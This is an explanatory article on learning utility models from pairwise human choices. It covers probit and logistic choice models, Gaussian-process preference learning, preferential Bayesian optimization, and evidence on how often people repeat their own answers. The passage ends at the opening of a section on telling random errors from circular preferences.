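# Can a utility model learned from pairwise human choices be trusted when the choices are noisy, inconsistent or changing?

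## How pairwise choices become a utility model that steers a search

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person values by asking them questions. A common question is the pairwise comparison, in which the person sees two options and says which they prefer. A computer can use a set of these answers to fit a *utility model*, a function that gives higher scores to options the person is more likely to prefer. Psychologists and economists have built such models for about a century, and since the late 2000s engineers have also used them to steer searches. The computer proposes two designs, policies or test cases, the person picks one, and the computer uses the answer to decide what to propose next.

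Pairwise comparisons are popular because the alternatives are difficult for people. A planner who wants to trade cost against reliability could in principle write down a formula for the trade-off, but Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* that decision makers often cannot do this. Most people can still choose between two plans, but not always consistently. They reverse earlier choices, sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and may change their minds over a long session, whereas most utility models assume one fixed utility function plus random error. How much a fitted model can be trusted depends on how it handles such answers.

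For example, a regional grid operator might have too little power for a heat wave. Each plan sets how much power each district gets each hour. There are many possible plans, including A, B and C, and an official has to compare them two at a time.

### The search loop

A search of this kind repeats a short cycle:

1. Show the person two options.
2. Record which one they choose.
3. Refit the utility model to all the answers so far.
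4. Use an *acquisition function*, a rule that scores every possible next pair, to find the pair most worth asking about.
5. Show that pair, and carry on until the budget of questions runs out. Then report the option that the model rates best.

*Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) presents this loop as a general algorithm of the same name. Ordinary Bayesian optimization searches for the best option when each test is expensive, as with alloy recipes. It fits a probabilistic model to the measurements so far and uses the model to choose the next test. The preferential version works from a record of which option won each comparison rather than from measurements.

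Because the model determines which questions the person sees, an early mistake can steer later questions away from the region that would have exposed it. In a one-off survey, the questions are set in advance, so a bad model does not harm the data.

### From utilities to choice probabilities

The standard link between a score and a choice goes back to 1927, when the psychologist Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the observation that one observer, asked about the same pair on different occasions, gives different answers. He concluded that the impression an object makes fluctuates around a typical value, and that the observer picks whichever object makes the stronger impression at that moment. In modern notation, option A has a utility u(A), and on each occasion the person perceives u(A) plus a random error from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation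 σ. B gets an error of its own. The difference between two such errors has standard deviation √2·σ, so

P(A over B) = Φ( (u(A) − u(B)) / (√2·σ) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Statisticians call this the probit likelihood.

Suppose the official's utilities are 1.0 for plan A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, and the noise σ is 0.5. Then

P(A over B) = Φ(0.5 / (√2·0.5)) = Φ(0.71) ≈ 0.76

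P(A over C) = Φ(1.0 / (√2·0.5)) = Φ(1.41) ≈ 0.92

The utility gap between B and C is the same as between A and B, so the probability of choosing B over C is also 0.76. An official with stable values would therefore pick the worse of two neighbouring plans about one time in four. If the official compares each of the three pairs once, with independent errors, about one set of answers in ten will be circular (for example, A over B, B over C, and C over A), although the utilities are in strict order.

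The main rival to the probit formula is the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)) / s))

Here s is a noise scale. The same model of fluctuating impressions produces this logistic curve if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is slightly lopsided, instead of a normal one. González and colleagues use the logistic form. The logistic and probit curves are hard to tell apart over the range of gaps that most experiments cover. With s set to 0.433, the logistic formula also gives 0.76 for A over B, and it gives 0.91 for A over C, where the probit gave 0.92. The curves differ more in the tails. For a gap of 2.0, the probit formula predicts a wrong answer about once in 430 comparisons, and the logistic formula about once in 100. A single careless click on an easy question therefore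 distorts a probit fit much more than a logistic one.

Noise figures from different papers may not be directly comparable, because some papers attach one error to the comparison as a whole and drop the √2. Without the √2, the same utilities and the same σ of 0.5 give P(A over B) = Φ(1) ≈ 0.84. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, 2024) presents both forms.

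### Utility has no unit except the noise

The probit formula depends only on the ratio of the utility gap to σ. Doubling the utilities and the noise together leaves every probability where it was, while doubling the utilities alone does not:

| Comparison | Utilities 1, 0.5, 0; noise 0.5 | Utilities 2, 1, 0; noise 1 | Utilities 2, 1, 0; noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
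| B over C | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| A over C | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.998 |

An official with utilities 1, 0.5, 0 and noise 0.5 cannot be distinguished from one with utilities 2, 1, 0 and noise 1, however many comparisons are collected. Adding the same constant to every utility also leaves the choices unchanged, because the constant cancels. Hensher and Greene explain that in the choice models economists use, any common scaling of the utilities gives the same observed choices, so the analyst has to fix the error variance before estimating anything. Thurstone used the noise as his unit of measurement. In his simplest case, the distance between two objects is 1.4142 times the z-score of the proportion of judgments in favour of one of them. If an official picks A over B 76% of the time, the z-score is 0.71, which puts A about one noise unit above B.

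Someone who cares a great deal about the difference between two plans but answers carelessly will therefore look just like someone who answers carefully and hardly cares. If the official gets tired after lunch and the noise doubles, the utility gaps fitted to the afternoon's answers shrink by half, even though the official's opinion of the plans hasn't changed. The noise level doesn't affect the ranking of the plans, but comparing the size of utility gaps between two people or two sessions only makes sense if there is a separate reason to think the noise was the same.

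The noise also supplies information. A person who never erred would reveal only the order of the options because, as Benavoli notes, any increasing transformation of a utility function represents the same consistent preferences. Such choices would support utilities of 1, 0.99 and 0 just as well as 1, 0.5 and 0. The answers carry evidence about how far apart the plans are only because the official sometimes picks B over A and, much more rarely, C over A.

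### From answers to a utility function with error bars

The formulas above assume the utilities are known. A search has to infer them from the person's answers, and for far more options than the person will ever see. *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) gives a method for this, which Lin and colleagues, among others, build on.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before any answers come in, it treats the utilities of any set of options as jointly normal with mean zero, and with correlations that depend on how similar the options are. In Chu and Ghahramani's simplest version, the correlation between options x and x′ is exp(−(κ/2)·‖x − x′‖²), which is close to 1 for near-identical options and close to 0 for very different ones. A larger κ makes the correlation fall faster with distance. The model therefore assumes that similar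 options have similar utilities, but not that utility follows a straight line or any other fixed formula.

For example, suppose the model starts with a standard deviation of 1 for every plan's utility, σ is 0.5, and plans A and B are so different that their utilities are uncorrelated. If the official picks A over B, Bayes' theorem raises the expected utility of A from 0 to 0.50 and lowers that of B to −0.50. The expected utility of a fourth plan, D, which the official has never seen, also rises to 0.40, because its utility has a correlation of 0.8 with A's and none with B's. The standard deviation for A drops only from 1 to 0.86, so the model remains almost as uncertain about A as before.

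With many answers, the posterior distribution is the prior multiplied by the probit probability of each answer in turn. The most probable utilities are the ones that minimise

S(f) = −Σₖ ln Φ(zₖ) + ½ fᵀΣ⁻¹f

where f lists the utilities of the options compared so far, zₖ is the utility gap in comparison k (chosen option minus rejected one) divided by √2·σ, and Σ is the matrix of prior covariances. The sum of logarithms penalises utilities that contradict the answers. The other term penalises utilities that differ sharply between similar options. Chu and Ghahramani prove that S is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a false minimum that depends on where the computer started.

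The exact posterior has no simple form, so Chu and Ghahramani use the Laplace approximation, which replaces it with a normal distribution centred on the minimum of S. The spread of that distribution depends on how sharply S curves there. They choose κ and σ by maximising the evidence, which is the probability of the recorded answers averaged over all the utility functions that the prior allows. Either the noise or the typical size of the utilities has to be fixed before the other can be estimated. Chu and Ghahramani can estimate the noise σ because their prior fixes the size at 1, while Benavoli sets the noise to 1 and estimates the size.

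For a new pair of options r and s, the predicted probability is

P(r over s) = Φ( (μᵣ − μₛ) / σ\* ), with σ\*² = 2σ² + the variance of the estimated gap

where μᵣ and μₛ are the estimated utilities. Suppose the model has the gap between A and B right at 0.5 and has σ right at 0.5, but the variance of its estimate of the gap is also 0.5. Then σ\* is 1, and the prediction is Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69 where full knowledge would give 0.76. Ignorance about the utilities pulls predictions towards a coin toss, which is the right direction. More questions shrink the variance of the estimated gap. They do nothing to 2σ², which is a property of the person.

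Benavoli illustrates how many answers a utility model needs with a fictional person, Alice, whose utility curve for home temperature has three peaks, for exercising, working and relaxing. She compares pairs of whole-degree temperatures between 10 and 25 °C. After 19 comparisons, none of which involved 18 degrees, the posterior for the difference in utility between 20 and 18 degrees spans zero. After 40, the model correctly gives a probability close to 1 that Alice prefers 20, although she never compared those two directly. The result also holds when Alice makes a few mistakes. This is encouraging, but temperature is a single number and there were only 16 options. A power plan might take dozens of numbers to describe, and similarity between plans is then a much weaker guide to preference.

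### Designs or outcomes

So far x has stood for an option, however it is described. It can describe the design itself, such as the quota of each district and the setting of each switch, as it does in the work of González and colleagues. A utility model over designs then has to learn both what the settings do and how much the official likes the result. Alternatively, x can describe measured outcomes, such as cost, hours without power and the difference in outages between rich and poor districts. One model then predicts the outcomes f(x) of a design, another predicts the utility g(y) of a set of outcomes y, and the search maximises g(f(x)).

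Lin and colleagues argue that when experiments are slow, the decision maker should compare outcomes rather than designs. To compare two designs, the decision maker has to wait for both experiments to be run before each question. Their procedure alternates between a preference stage and an experimentation stage. In the preference stage, a short interactive session, the decision maker compares pairs of outcomes. In the experimentation stage, a batch of designs is tested in parallel. The outcomes being compared can be hypothetical, so the preference stage needs no new experiments. In their simulations, this procedure outperformed preferential optimization over designs. It also outperformed methods that map out every efficient trade-off between the outcomes, most of which don't interest the decision maker.

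The split also helps anyone who has to judge such a system, because an engineer can check the outcome model against measurements without consulting the official. Only the utility model depends on human answers. However, the utility model takes only the listed outcomes into account. If the official cares about keeping hospitals running and no metric covers hospitals, choices based on that concern will look like noise. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses the split to test power-grid allocation policies among other things, explicitly assumes that the tester knows the complete set of metrics beforehand. That seems reasonable for cost but much less so for fairness.

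### Choosing the next question

Most acquisition functions balance exploitation (asking about options that already look good) with exploration (asking where the model is unsure). Expected improvement, a standard rule from ordinary Bayesian optimization, scores an option by how much it would beat the current best on average, counting any shortfall as zero. Suppose the best plan so far has a utility of 1.0. Plan E has an estimated utility of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and plan F has an estimated utility of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected improvement is 0.0004 for E and 0.084 for F, so the search tries F.

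Now suppose the model understates its uncertainty and gives F a standard deviation of 0.1. F's score falls to 0.00004, below E's, and the search may never evaluate F, even though the utility estimates have not changed. Inaccurate error bars can therefore ruin a search even when the utilities are roughly right.

Comparisons complicate this further because the rule has to choose a pair of options. González and colleagues fit their Gaussian process to pairs, which doubles the number of inputs, and rate each option by its probability of beating another drawn at random. They then compare three rules for choosing pairs.

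Pure exploration selects the pair for which the model's estimate of the win probability is most uncertain, which is not necessarily the pair with the least predictable winner. Two equally good plans will split the answers evenly forever, so further questions are wasted once the model has established the tie. A version of expected improvement selects the pair whose answer should most raise the rating of the best option. The last rule, dueling Thompson sampling, draws one preference function at random from the posterior and selects the option that would be best if that function were true. It then pairs this option with the opponent against which its win probability is most uncertain.

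González and colleagues tested these rules on four standard mathematical functions with one or two inputs, starting from 5 random comparisons and allowing 200 more. Dueling Thompson sampling was consistently the best. The expected-improvement rule tended to settle too early on options that already looked good, and was so slow that they ran it on only one of the functions. An earlier method by Eric Brochu did poorly, which they attributed to its greedy choice of questions and a badly calibrated model. They also ran an algorithm that ignores similarity between options, on a grid of about 900 options. It had to visit every option before it made any progress and needed thousands of comparisons, which gives some idea of how much assuming similarity reduces the number of comparisons needed.

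In all these tests, a program with a known utility function simulated the decision maker, and it made errors according to the same logistic formula that the models assumed. The results are a fair guide to which acquisition function to use when the assumptions hold, but they don't show how well any of the functions would work with a person whose choices violate those assumptions.

Lin and colleagues base their rule on a more direct measure, which is how much the answer will improve the final recommendation on average. Computing this exactly is too slow for a live session, so they approximate it by scoring each pair by the expected utility of the better of the two outcomes. This favours pairs where both outcomes have a real chance of being excellent.

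### What the model assumes, and how people break it

The person is assumed to have one utility function, which stays fixed during the search. Errors in different answers are assumed to be independent and to follow the distribution implied by the likelihood, which is probit or logistic. Papers rarely discuss these assumptions at length, though Parashar and colleagues do state the assumption that the criterion is fixed.

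Independence is probably the easiest assumption to overlook. Chu and Ghahramani multiply the probabilities of the separate answers, which is correct only if the errors in those answers are independent. Benavoli simulates a person who misjudges each temperature by a fixed amount in every comparison that involves it, as if from a draught in the house. With 80 such answers, the ordinary probit model fitted the misjudgments as if they were preferences, so its utility curve was wrong and the uncertainty band around it was too narrow. A model with shared errors avoided this. Asking the same question twice will not reveal the problem, because a person with fixed misjudgments never contradicts themselves.

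Thurstone worried that the two errors in a single comparison might be correlated. An observer in a generous mood may overrate both objects, and the errors then partly cancel. With a correlation of 0.5, P(A over B) in the grid example rises from 0.76 to 0.84. A correlation that is the same for every pair only rescales the utilities, but one that varies across pairs distorts the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

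People depart from the assumptions in three main ways: noise, circular preferences and drift.

Noise is random variation between answers that doesn't reflect a lasting change. Some of it is *response noise*, where the official misreads a figure or clicks the wrong button while their underlying utility stays the same. The likelihood is designed to account for these errors, and they cause problems only when they are correlated or follow a different distribution from the one assumed. *Preference noise* is random variation in the weights the official applies, such as caring more about outages on one question and more about cost on the next. The standard formula fits this less well, because a momentary increase in concern about outages raises the utility of all reliable plans together.

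Preferences can also be circular. The official might reliably prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because cost stands out when comparing A and B, outages when comparing B and C, and fairness when comparing C and A. No set of scores can represent these preferences, since u(A) would have to be greater than itself. A standard utility model will still give each plan a score. If the three preferences are equally firm and the prior treats the plans alike, the best fit gives all three plans the same utility. The model then predicts a 50% chance of either choice in each pair, even though the official chooses the same way nearly every time. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (Chau et al., 2022) rejects the premise that one hidden utility function can rank all the options, and proposes a Gaussian process model that allows circular preferences.

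Drift is a lasting change in the person's preferences during the search. It can be sudden, as when a plan reveals a drawback the official had never considered, or gradual, as the official learns what is achievable. A model that gives every answer equal weight will average the old preferences with the new ones.

These departures can produce very similar data. Suppose the official has chosen A over B in 30 of 40 comparisons. A stable but noisy person with the utilities given earlier would, on average, choose A that often. Someone who firmly preferred A for the first 30 questions and has firmly preferred B ever since would also choose A 30 times. A model that ignores the order of the answers fits the same utilities to both people, so it wrongly predicts that the person who changed their mind will choose A next.

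### What "trusted" could mean

There are at least four things that someone might want from a utility model, and a model can deliver one without the others.

The model might predict the person's choices, but noise limits how accurate it can be. Even someone who knew the official's utilities exactly would predict the choice between A and B correctly only 76% of the time. A raw accuracy of 76% could therefore be the best achievable or mediocre, depending on how noisy the person's choices are.

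The model might rank the plans correctly. This is less demanding, since utilities of 10, 5 and 0 give the same ranking as 1, 0.5 and 0. But with noise of 0.5, the larger utilities also imply that the official will almost never choose B over A. A system that relied on that prediction would stop asking the official for comparisons too soon.

The model might be *calibrated*, meaning that options it gives an 80% chance of winning do win about 80% of the time. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If the screen shows the two plans in random order, a model that gives every left-hand plan a 50% chance will be perfectly calibrated, but its predictions won't help identify which plan the person prefers.

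Or the model might lead the search to an option that the person endorses. It can do this even if it is badly wrong about poor plans, as long as it is right about the best ones. Good average accuracy on random pairs is weak evidence that it will succeed, because the search ends up among a few extreme plans that a random sample would rarely include. In a simulation, researchers can measure success as *regret*, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best available one by the person's true utility. Nobody knows a real person's true utility, so the nearest substitute is to ask the person whether they endorse the chosen option.

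Lin and colleagues do roughly that. At the end, they show the decision maker the outcomes of every design that has run and let them choose, using the learned utility at most to sort the list. This requires much less of the model, which only has to get a good plan onto the list. But the final choice is one more noisy comparison, so the official in the grid example, shown plans A and B at the end, would still choose B about one time in four.

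## Measuring how often a person repeats the same answer

If the official would pick plan B over plan A one time in four, a single answer can't show this, but asking the same question again might. The plans haven't changed, so if the two answers differ, no fixed utility function can explain both, however complicated it is. Repeated questions therefore measure unreliability without assuming anything about what the person values. Contradictions between answers to different questions are harder to interpret, because a more flexible utility function might explain them.

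Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) note in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* that AI researchers who want to learn people's moral preferences almost always survey each person only once. They ran two experiments to find out what a single survey misses.

### Ten sessions of kidney decisions

Participants recruited online chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. They judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Study One described each patient by years of life gained, number of children, past drinking and past crimes. Study Two used years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity.

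Six pairs appeared in every session, once in Study One and twice in Study Two, so anyone who finished Study Two saw each pair 20 times. The patients swapped sides at random and the features changed order between showings, which made the repeats harder to recognise. Many people dropped out, and the analysis covers only the 19 of 30 people in Study One and 52 of 82 in Study Two who answered at least 300 of the 600 questions. People who answer that many questions are probably more conscientious than average, so the results may slightly overstate how consistently people answer.

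Boerstler and colleagues showed participants the same pairs of patients repeatedly and defined stability as the share of times a participant chose the patient they favored more often in that pair. In Study Two, average stability was 99.0% to 99.6% on three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 85.8% to 87.9% on three pairs that divided the participants. Stability was higher on Study One's three supposedly controversial pairs (89.7% to 95.3%), but on two of them, about 92% of choices went to the same patient.

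In one of the divisive pairs, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent. Patient B would gain 20 years, had waited three years and had no dependents. Participants chose A 52.9% of the time overall, but the average participant gave their usual answer on 86.4% of showings. Most people therefore had a view rather than guessing, and they were split almost evenly between the two patients.

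Stability varied a lot from person to person. Only 5 of the 52 participants in Study Two never changed their answer on any of the six pairs. On each divisive pair, 15 to 23 people never changed their answer, while three or four had a stability below 60%, about what coin flips would produce.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the instability. In Study Two, participants were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in under 2% of trials. Unless they confirmed without checking, misclicks can't explain much of the instability. Slower answers were also no more stable. Stability was 93.1% over all the repeated pairs and 92.1% for answers that took at least nine seconds. On the divisive pairs, participants took longer when they went against their usual choice, averaging 11.4 to 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 to 10.0 seconds for their usual choices. Discarding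 quick answers would therefore help little here.

How close the participant considers the two patients explains stability better. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's choices and used it to score every patient. On the divisive pairs, the gap in scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with stability. Noisy answers shrink the fitted weights, which could have produced a correlation by itself, but the researchers had rescaled each participant's weights to the same overall length. The number of features that differed seemed to matter much less, since one of the 99% pairs differed on all five.

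The probit and logistic formulas predict this pattern, which gives the standard models some support. But it is a problem for a search, because close pairs provide the most information about where a person's preference switches. An acquisition function that selects informative questions will therefore tend to select the ones that people answer least reliably.

### Comparing one session's model with the next

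Six repeated pairs reveal little about a person's other preferences, so Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models of the same person predicted the same choice. For Study Two they ran the models on all 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, and on as few as 62.8% for individual participants.

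Models trained on only 60 answers each will disagree somewhat even if the person answers consistently. To measure this, the researchers replaced each participant's choices with those of a fixed rule: favour whoever has waited longer, break ties by number of dependents, and so on. Models trained on different sessions of the rule's choices agreed 88.6% of the time. The shortage of data could therefore explain more than half of the 20% disagreement between models of the same person, which leaves about nine points that could come from changes in how people answered. Models of two different people agreed 73.4% of the time, only about six points less than two models of the same person.

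Boerstler and colleagues interpret the nine-point gap as evidence that participants changed how they decided between sessions. They may be right, but a person with constant weights and ordinary response noise would also produce worse fits, and so less agreement, than the fixed rule, which had no noise. A noisy version of the rule would have been a fairer baseline. Distinguishing noise from real change requires evidence about the order of the answers, which matters most for handling drift.

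Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used a similar design with a larger group, 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. On average, participants went against their usual choice on 6% to 20% of showings, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. The researchers also trained a model for each person and tested it on answers left out of training. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and session models were both unstable than for those whose answers and session models were both stable. Some of that extra error would remain even with a perfect model.

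### What a reversal rate implies

The reversal rate is the share of repeated comparisons that a person answers against their own usual choice, so a stability of 86% is a reversal rate of 14%. Call this rate p, and suppose that the answers are independent. Two showings of the same pair give different answers if the usual choice comes first and the other second, which has probability (1 − p)p, or if they come the other way round, which has probability p(1 − p). So

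P(two answers differ) = 2p(1 − p)

With p = 0.14 this is 0.24, so the same person can have a 14% reversal rate and contradict themselves 24% of the time when asked twice. The official from the grid example, who picks B over A with probability 0.24, would give two different answers about that pair 36% of the time if asked twice.

The reversal rate also limits how well any model can predict. Suppose a model predicts the usual choice with probability q and the other choice with probability 1 − q. It's right with probability

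q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p

which is largest at q = 1, because p is below one half. The best possible accuracy is 1 − p, or 86% in this example. A model could only beat this with information about the errors themselves, for instance if the person tends to click on the left when tired and the model knows the layout and the time.

The limit applies to predictions of single answers. A person's usual choice is easier to find, by asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer. With p = 0.14, the majority of three independent answers is wrong about 5% of the time, and the majority of five about 2%.

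The random forests of Boerstler and colleagues correctly predicted 96% of one Study Two participant's choices and 72% of another's. Without the two people's reversal rates (how often each changed their answer to a repeated question), it's unclear which model came closer to the best accuracy possible for its participant.

The limit also depends on the questions. If half of them are easy, with a reversal rate of 1%, and half are close, with a rate of 14%, the best possible accuracy is 92.5%. Once the search has found the good region and asks only close questions, the best possible accuracy drops to 86%. The model's measured accuracy could therefore fall by several points during a search even though the model hasn't got any worse.

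### Two ways that averages mislead

Measuring stability as the share of showings on which a person gave their more common answer makes it too high on average when there are few showings, because chance usually makes one answer more common. A person who flips a coin every time has a true stability of 50%. Over two showings, their measured stability averages 75%, since two matching answers count as 100% and two different answers count as 50%. The average is 62% over ten showings and still 59% over 20. The share of all possible pairs of showings on which the two answers differ is a safer statistic, because it has no such bias, however many showings there are. For someone who chose A eight times and B twice, 16 of the 45 pairs differ, which gives 36%.

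Averaging over people also hides differences between them, so a system that serves one official needs that official's own rate. If half of a group never reverse and the other half reverse 28% of the time, the average reversal rate is 14%, with a standard deviation of 14 points, which is close to what Boerstler and colleagues found on their divisive pairs. The formula implies that people in this group contradict themselves 24% of the time, but the true average is 20%, because half never do and the other half do so 40% of the time. The best possible accuracy is 100% for the first half and 72% for the second, so the average of 86% is wrong for everyone in the group.

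Many studies show each question only twice and report the share of answers that differ, which I'll call d in the formulas below. The average reversal rate can't be larger than d, because 2p(1 − p) is at least p whenever p is at most one half. It's smallest when every person and every pair has the same rate, and solving d = 2p(1 − p) then gives that rate. The best possible accuracy therefore lies between

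1 − d and ½(1 + √(1 − 2d))

If 20% of answers change, the range is 80% to 89%.

A model can therefore match people's choices more often than people match each other's, because it can always predict the more popular answer. Researchers sometimes treat the rate at which people agree as the upper limit on a model's accuracy. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and the paper takes this figure as a practical upper bound for a model trained on their labels. By the formula above, the best possible accuracy on a new expert's labels is between 71% and 83%. The paper's model reached 65.7%, so it may have had considerably more room to improve than the paper assumed. These figures measure disagreement between experts and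 not how often each expert would contradict themselves.

### How repeatable other people's choices are

Moral dilemmas give broadly similar results. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people twice, about a week apart, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five. On average over six scenarios, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint of the scale (range 8% to 20%), and another 11% moved onto or off it. This 14% is the share of answers that differed between two showings, so it isn't directly comparable with the 14% reversal rate in the kidney studies. The comparable rate would be nearer 8% if everyone were equally noisy. About 46% of participants never crossed the midpoint and another third crossed it just once, so the instability was spread over many people, with few crossings each.

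Health economists have collected a lot of this evidence because they use choices between descriptions of ill health to estimate how much people value different aspects of health. For *Test-Retest Reliability of Discrete Choice Experiment for Valuations of QLU-C10D Health States*, Gamper, Holzner and colleagues gave about 300 people in Germany and about 300 in France the same 16 choices twice, four to six weeks apart. The Germans repeated 80.2% of their choices and the French 70.6%. *Test-Retest Reliability of EQ-5D-5L Valuation Techniques* reports that people in Indonesia repeated 72.5% of their choices after two weeks.

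These two studies differ on whether the estimated utilities stayed stable. Gamper and colleagues found that they were quite consistent between test and retest, with correlations above 0.79, presumably because much of the noise averages out over many answers. In the Indonesian data, the relative importance of the different aspects of health shifted. A moderate rate of changed answers is compatible with either result, so it's worth refitting the utility model on the repeated answers and comparing the two fits.

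Other results depend heavily on the question. *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions* found 82.7% agreement on a stark comparison between being dead and being in the worst health state described. *Experience and rationality under risk* repeated choices where people were almost indifferent, and 70.8% were the same. The lowest figure comes from *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, where only 57.9% of answers to a single repeated question matched, although participants could also decline both options.

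Experts also contradict themselves. Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, asked chemists at the drug company Novartis to choose between pairs of molecules, and repeated some of the pairs in two preliminary rounds. The paper reports an average self-agreement of about 90%, with individual chemists between 79% and 100%. However, it also reports an average Cohen's kappa of about 0.6. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If chance agreement is 50%, a kappa of 0.6 corresponds to 80% agreement, and 90% would give 0.8. The figures are consistent if the percentages measure how often a chemist gave their more common answer to each pair. For a pair shown twice, that share is 100% if the answers match and 50% if they differ, so 80% agreement would produce an average of 90%. It seems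 safer to plan with 80%.

There is little direct evidence on how often people who judge language models' answers repeat their choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs (68%). Agreement was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", not far above the 50% expected by chance. The paper's reward model, a utility model for chatbot answers, predicted 72.8% of choices when restricted to the "much better" pairs. That is close to the 74% self-agreement, but the best possible accuracy on those pairs could be as high as 85%. Dropping weak preferences is reasonable when training a chatbot, but it isn't an option in a search that has narrowed its options to a few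 good ones, because the remaining preferences are all slight.

| Source | Choice between | Same answer twice | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamper and colleagues, Germany | Health states | 80% | 80–89% |
| Gamper and colleagues, France | Health states | 71% | 71–82% |
| *Test-Retest Reliability of EQ-5D-5L Valuation Techniques* | Health states | 73% | 73–84% |
| *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions* | Death or the worst health state | 83% | 83–90% |
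| *Experience and rationality under risk* | Options close to indifference | 71% | 71–82% |
| Choung and colleagues, from kappa | Molecules | 80% | 80–89% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Chatbot answers | 68% | 68–80% |

The last column comes from the formula above and ignores sampling error, which is large for the chatbot answers. The delays range from within a single session to six weeks, and agreement isn't obviously lower after longer delays. Question difficulty seems to matter more, although these studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

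Comparisons judged by a language model also need to be repeated. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two such judges changed about 14% of their verdicts when given identical comparisons again, and each changed more than 20% on eight of the 29 questions.

Unreliable annotators may also bias the results. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, scored annotators in two datasets of human ratings on how inconsistently they treated similar prompts. In their analysis of harm ratings, removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Similar prompts aren't exact repeats, so some of this inconsistency may have been a sensible response to real differences. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building repeated items into preference datasets, which would show how often people answer differently when the prompt is identical.

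### Designing the repeats

A search should repeat both easy and close pairs. A reversal on a pair where the model predicts a clear winner suggests that the person was inattentive or the model is badly wrong. Repeating close pairs shows how noisy the answers are on the kind of comparison the search will ask about most often, a problem that Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) explored in simulations in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. With 20 repeats, for example, the grid operator might use five easy pairs, ten close ones and five pairs drawn from the current best plans. The operator should fix the selection rule in advance. Repeating whichever answers looked odd would inflate the reversal rate, because a mistaken answer will usually flip back.

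The delay before repeating a question has to be long enough for the person to forget their answer but short enough that their opinion hasn't changed. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* describes retesting people on their basic life values within minutes, so that any change would reflect measurement error. An official's view of power cuts is probably less settled than those values. A sensible compromise is to repeat some pairs later in the same session, with perhaps 20 other questions in between, and others on a different day. If answers change much more often between days than within one, momentary error isn't the only cause.

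It's also better not to ask people for their reasons between the two showings. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews in which four people changed their minds about whether a patient's feature was relevant while they were reasoning about it. Such reasoning may well improve their judgment, but any change of answer it causes would be counted as inconsistency.

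The options should swap sides on about half of the repeats. Someone who always clicks on the left looks perfectly consistent if the layout never changes, but contradicts themselves every time it's reversed. Keeping the layout the same on the other half makes it easy to compare the two cases. Shuffling the order of the features and changing labels also helps, because participants are then less likely to recognise a repeat. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the names of the people in their dilemmas for this reason.

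The hard part is measuring the rate of changed answers precisely. If the official sees 20 pairs a second time and answers four of them differently, the estimated rate is 20%, but the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 44%.

| Changed answers | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0–17% |
| 4 of 20 | 20% | 6–44% |
| 8 of 40 | 20% | 9–36% |
| 20 of 100 | 20% | 13–29% |

These intervals treat the repeats as independent, so they're too narrow if something like tiredness affected many of the official's answers that day. Twenty repeats are enough to rule out coin flipping, which would produce four or fewer changes less than 1% of the time. But they leave the noise level in a utility model too uncertain, since a 6% rate of change would mean a fairly consistent official and 44% would mean one who answers nearly at random. Forty repeats would be better, and the extra ones aren't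 wasted, because each is also used as an ordinary answer when fitting the model. If several officials use the system, their pooled rate is a reasonable starting estimate for each, though the kidney studies suggest that individual rates will be far from it.

Even asking the same question a hundred times would not reveal a consistent misunderstanding or the fixed misjudgments in Benavoli's simulation. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can have excellent test-retest reliability while answering a different question from the one intended.

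## Telling random errors from circular preferences

Repeating questions shows how noisy a person's answers are, but not whether their preferences are circular. An official could prefer plan A to B, B to C and C to A, and answer the same way every time. A small set of answers can look the same whether the cause is random error or circular preferences. Asking more questions averages out random errors, but if the preferences are circular, it only reduces the uncertainty in a utility model's estimates without making them describe the official.

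### Transitivity for people who sometimes err

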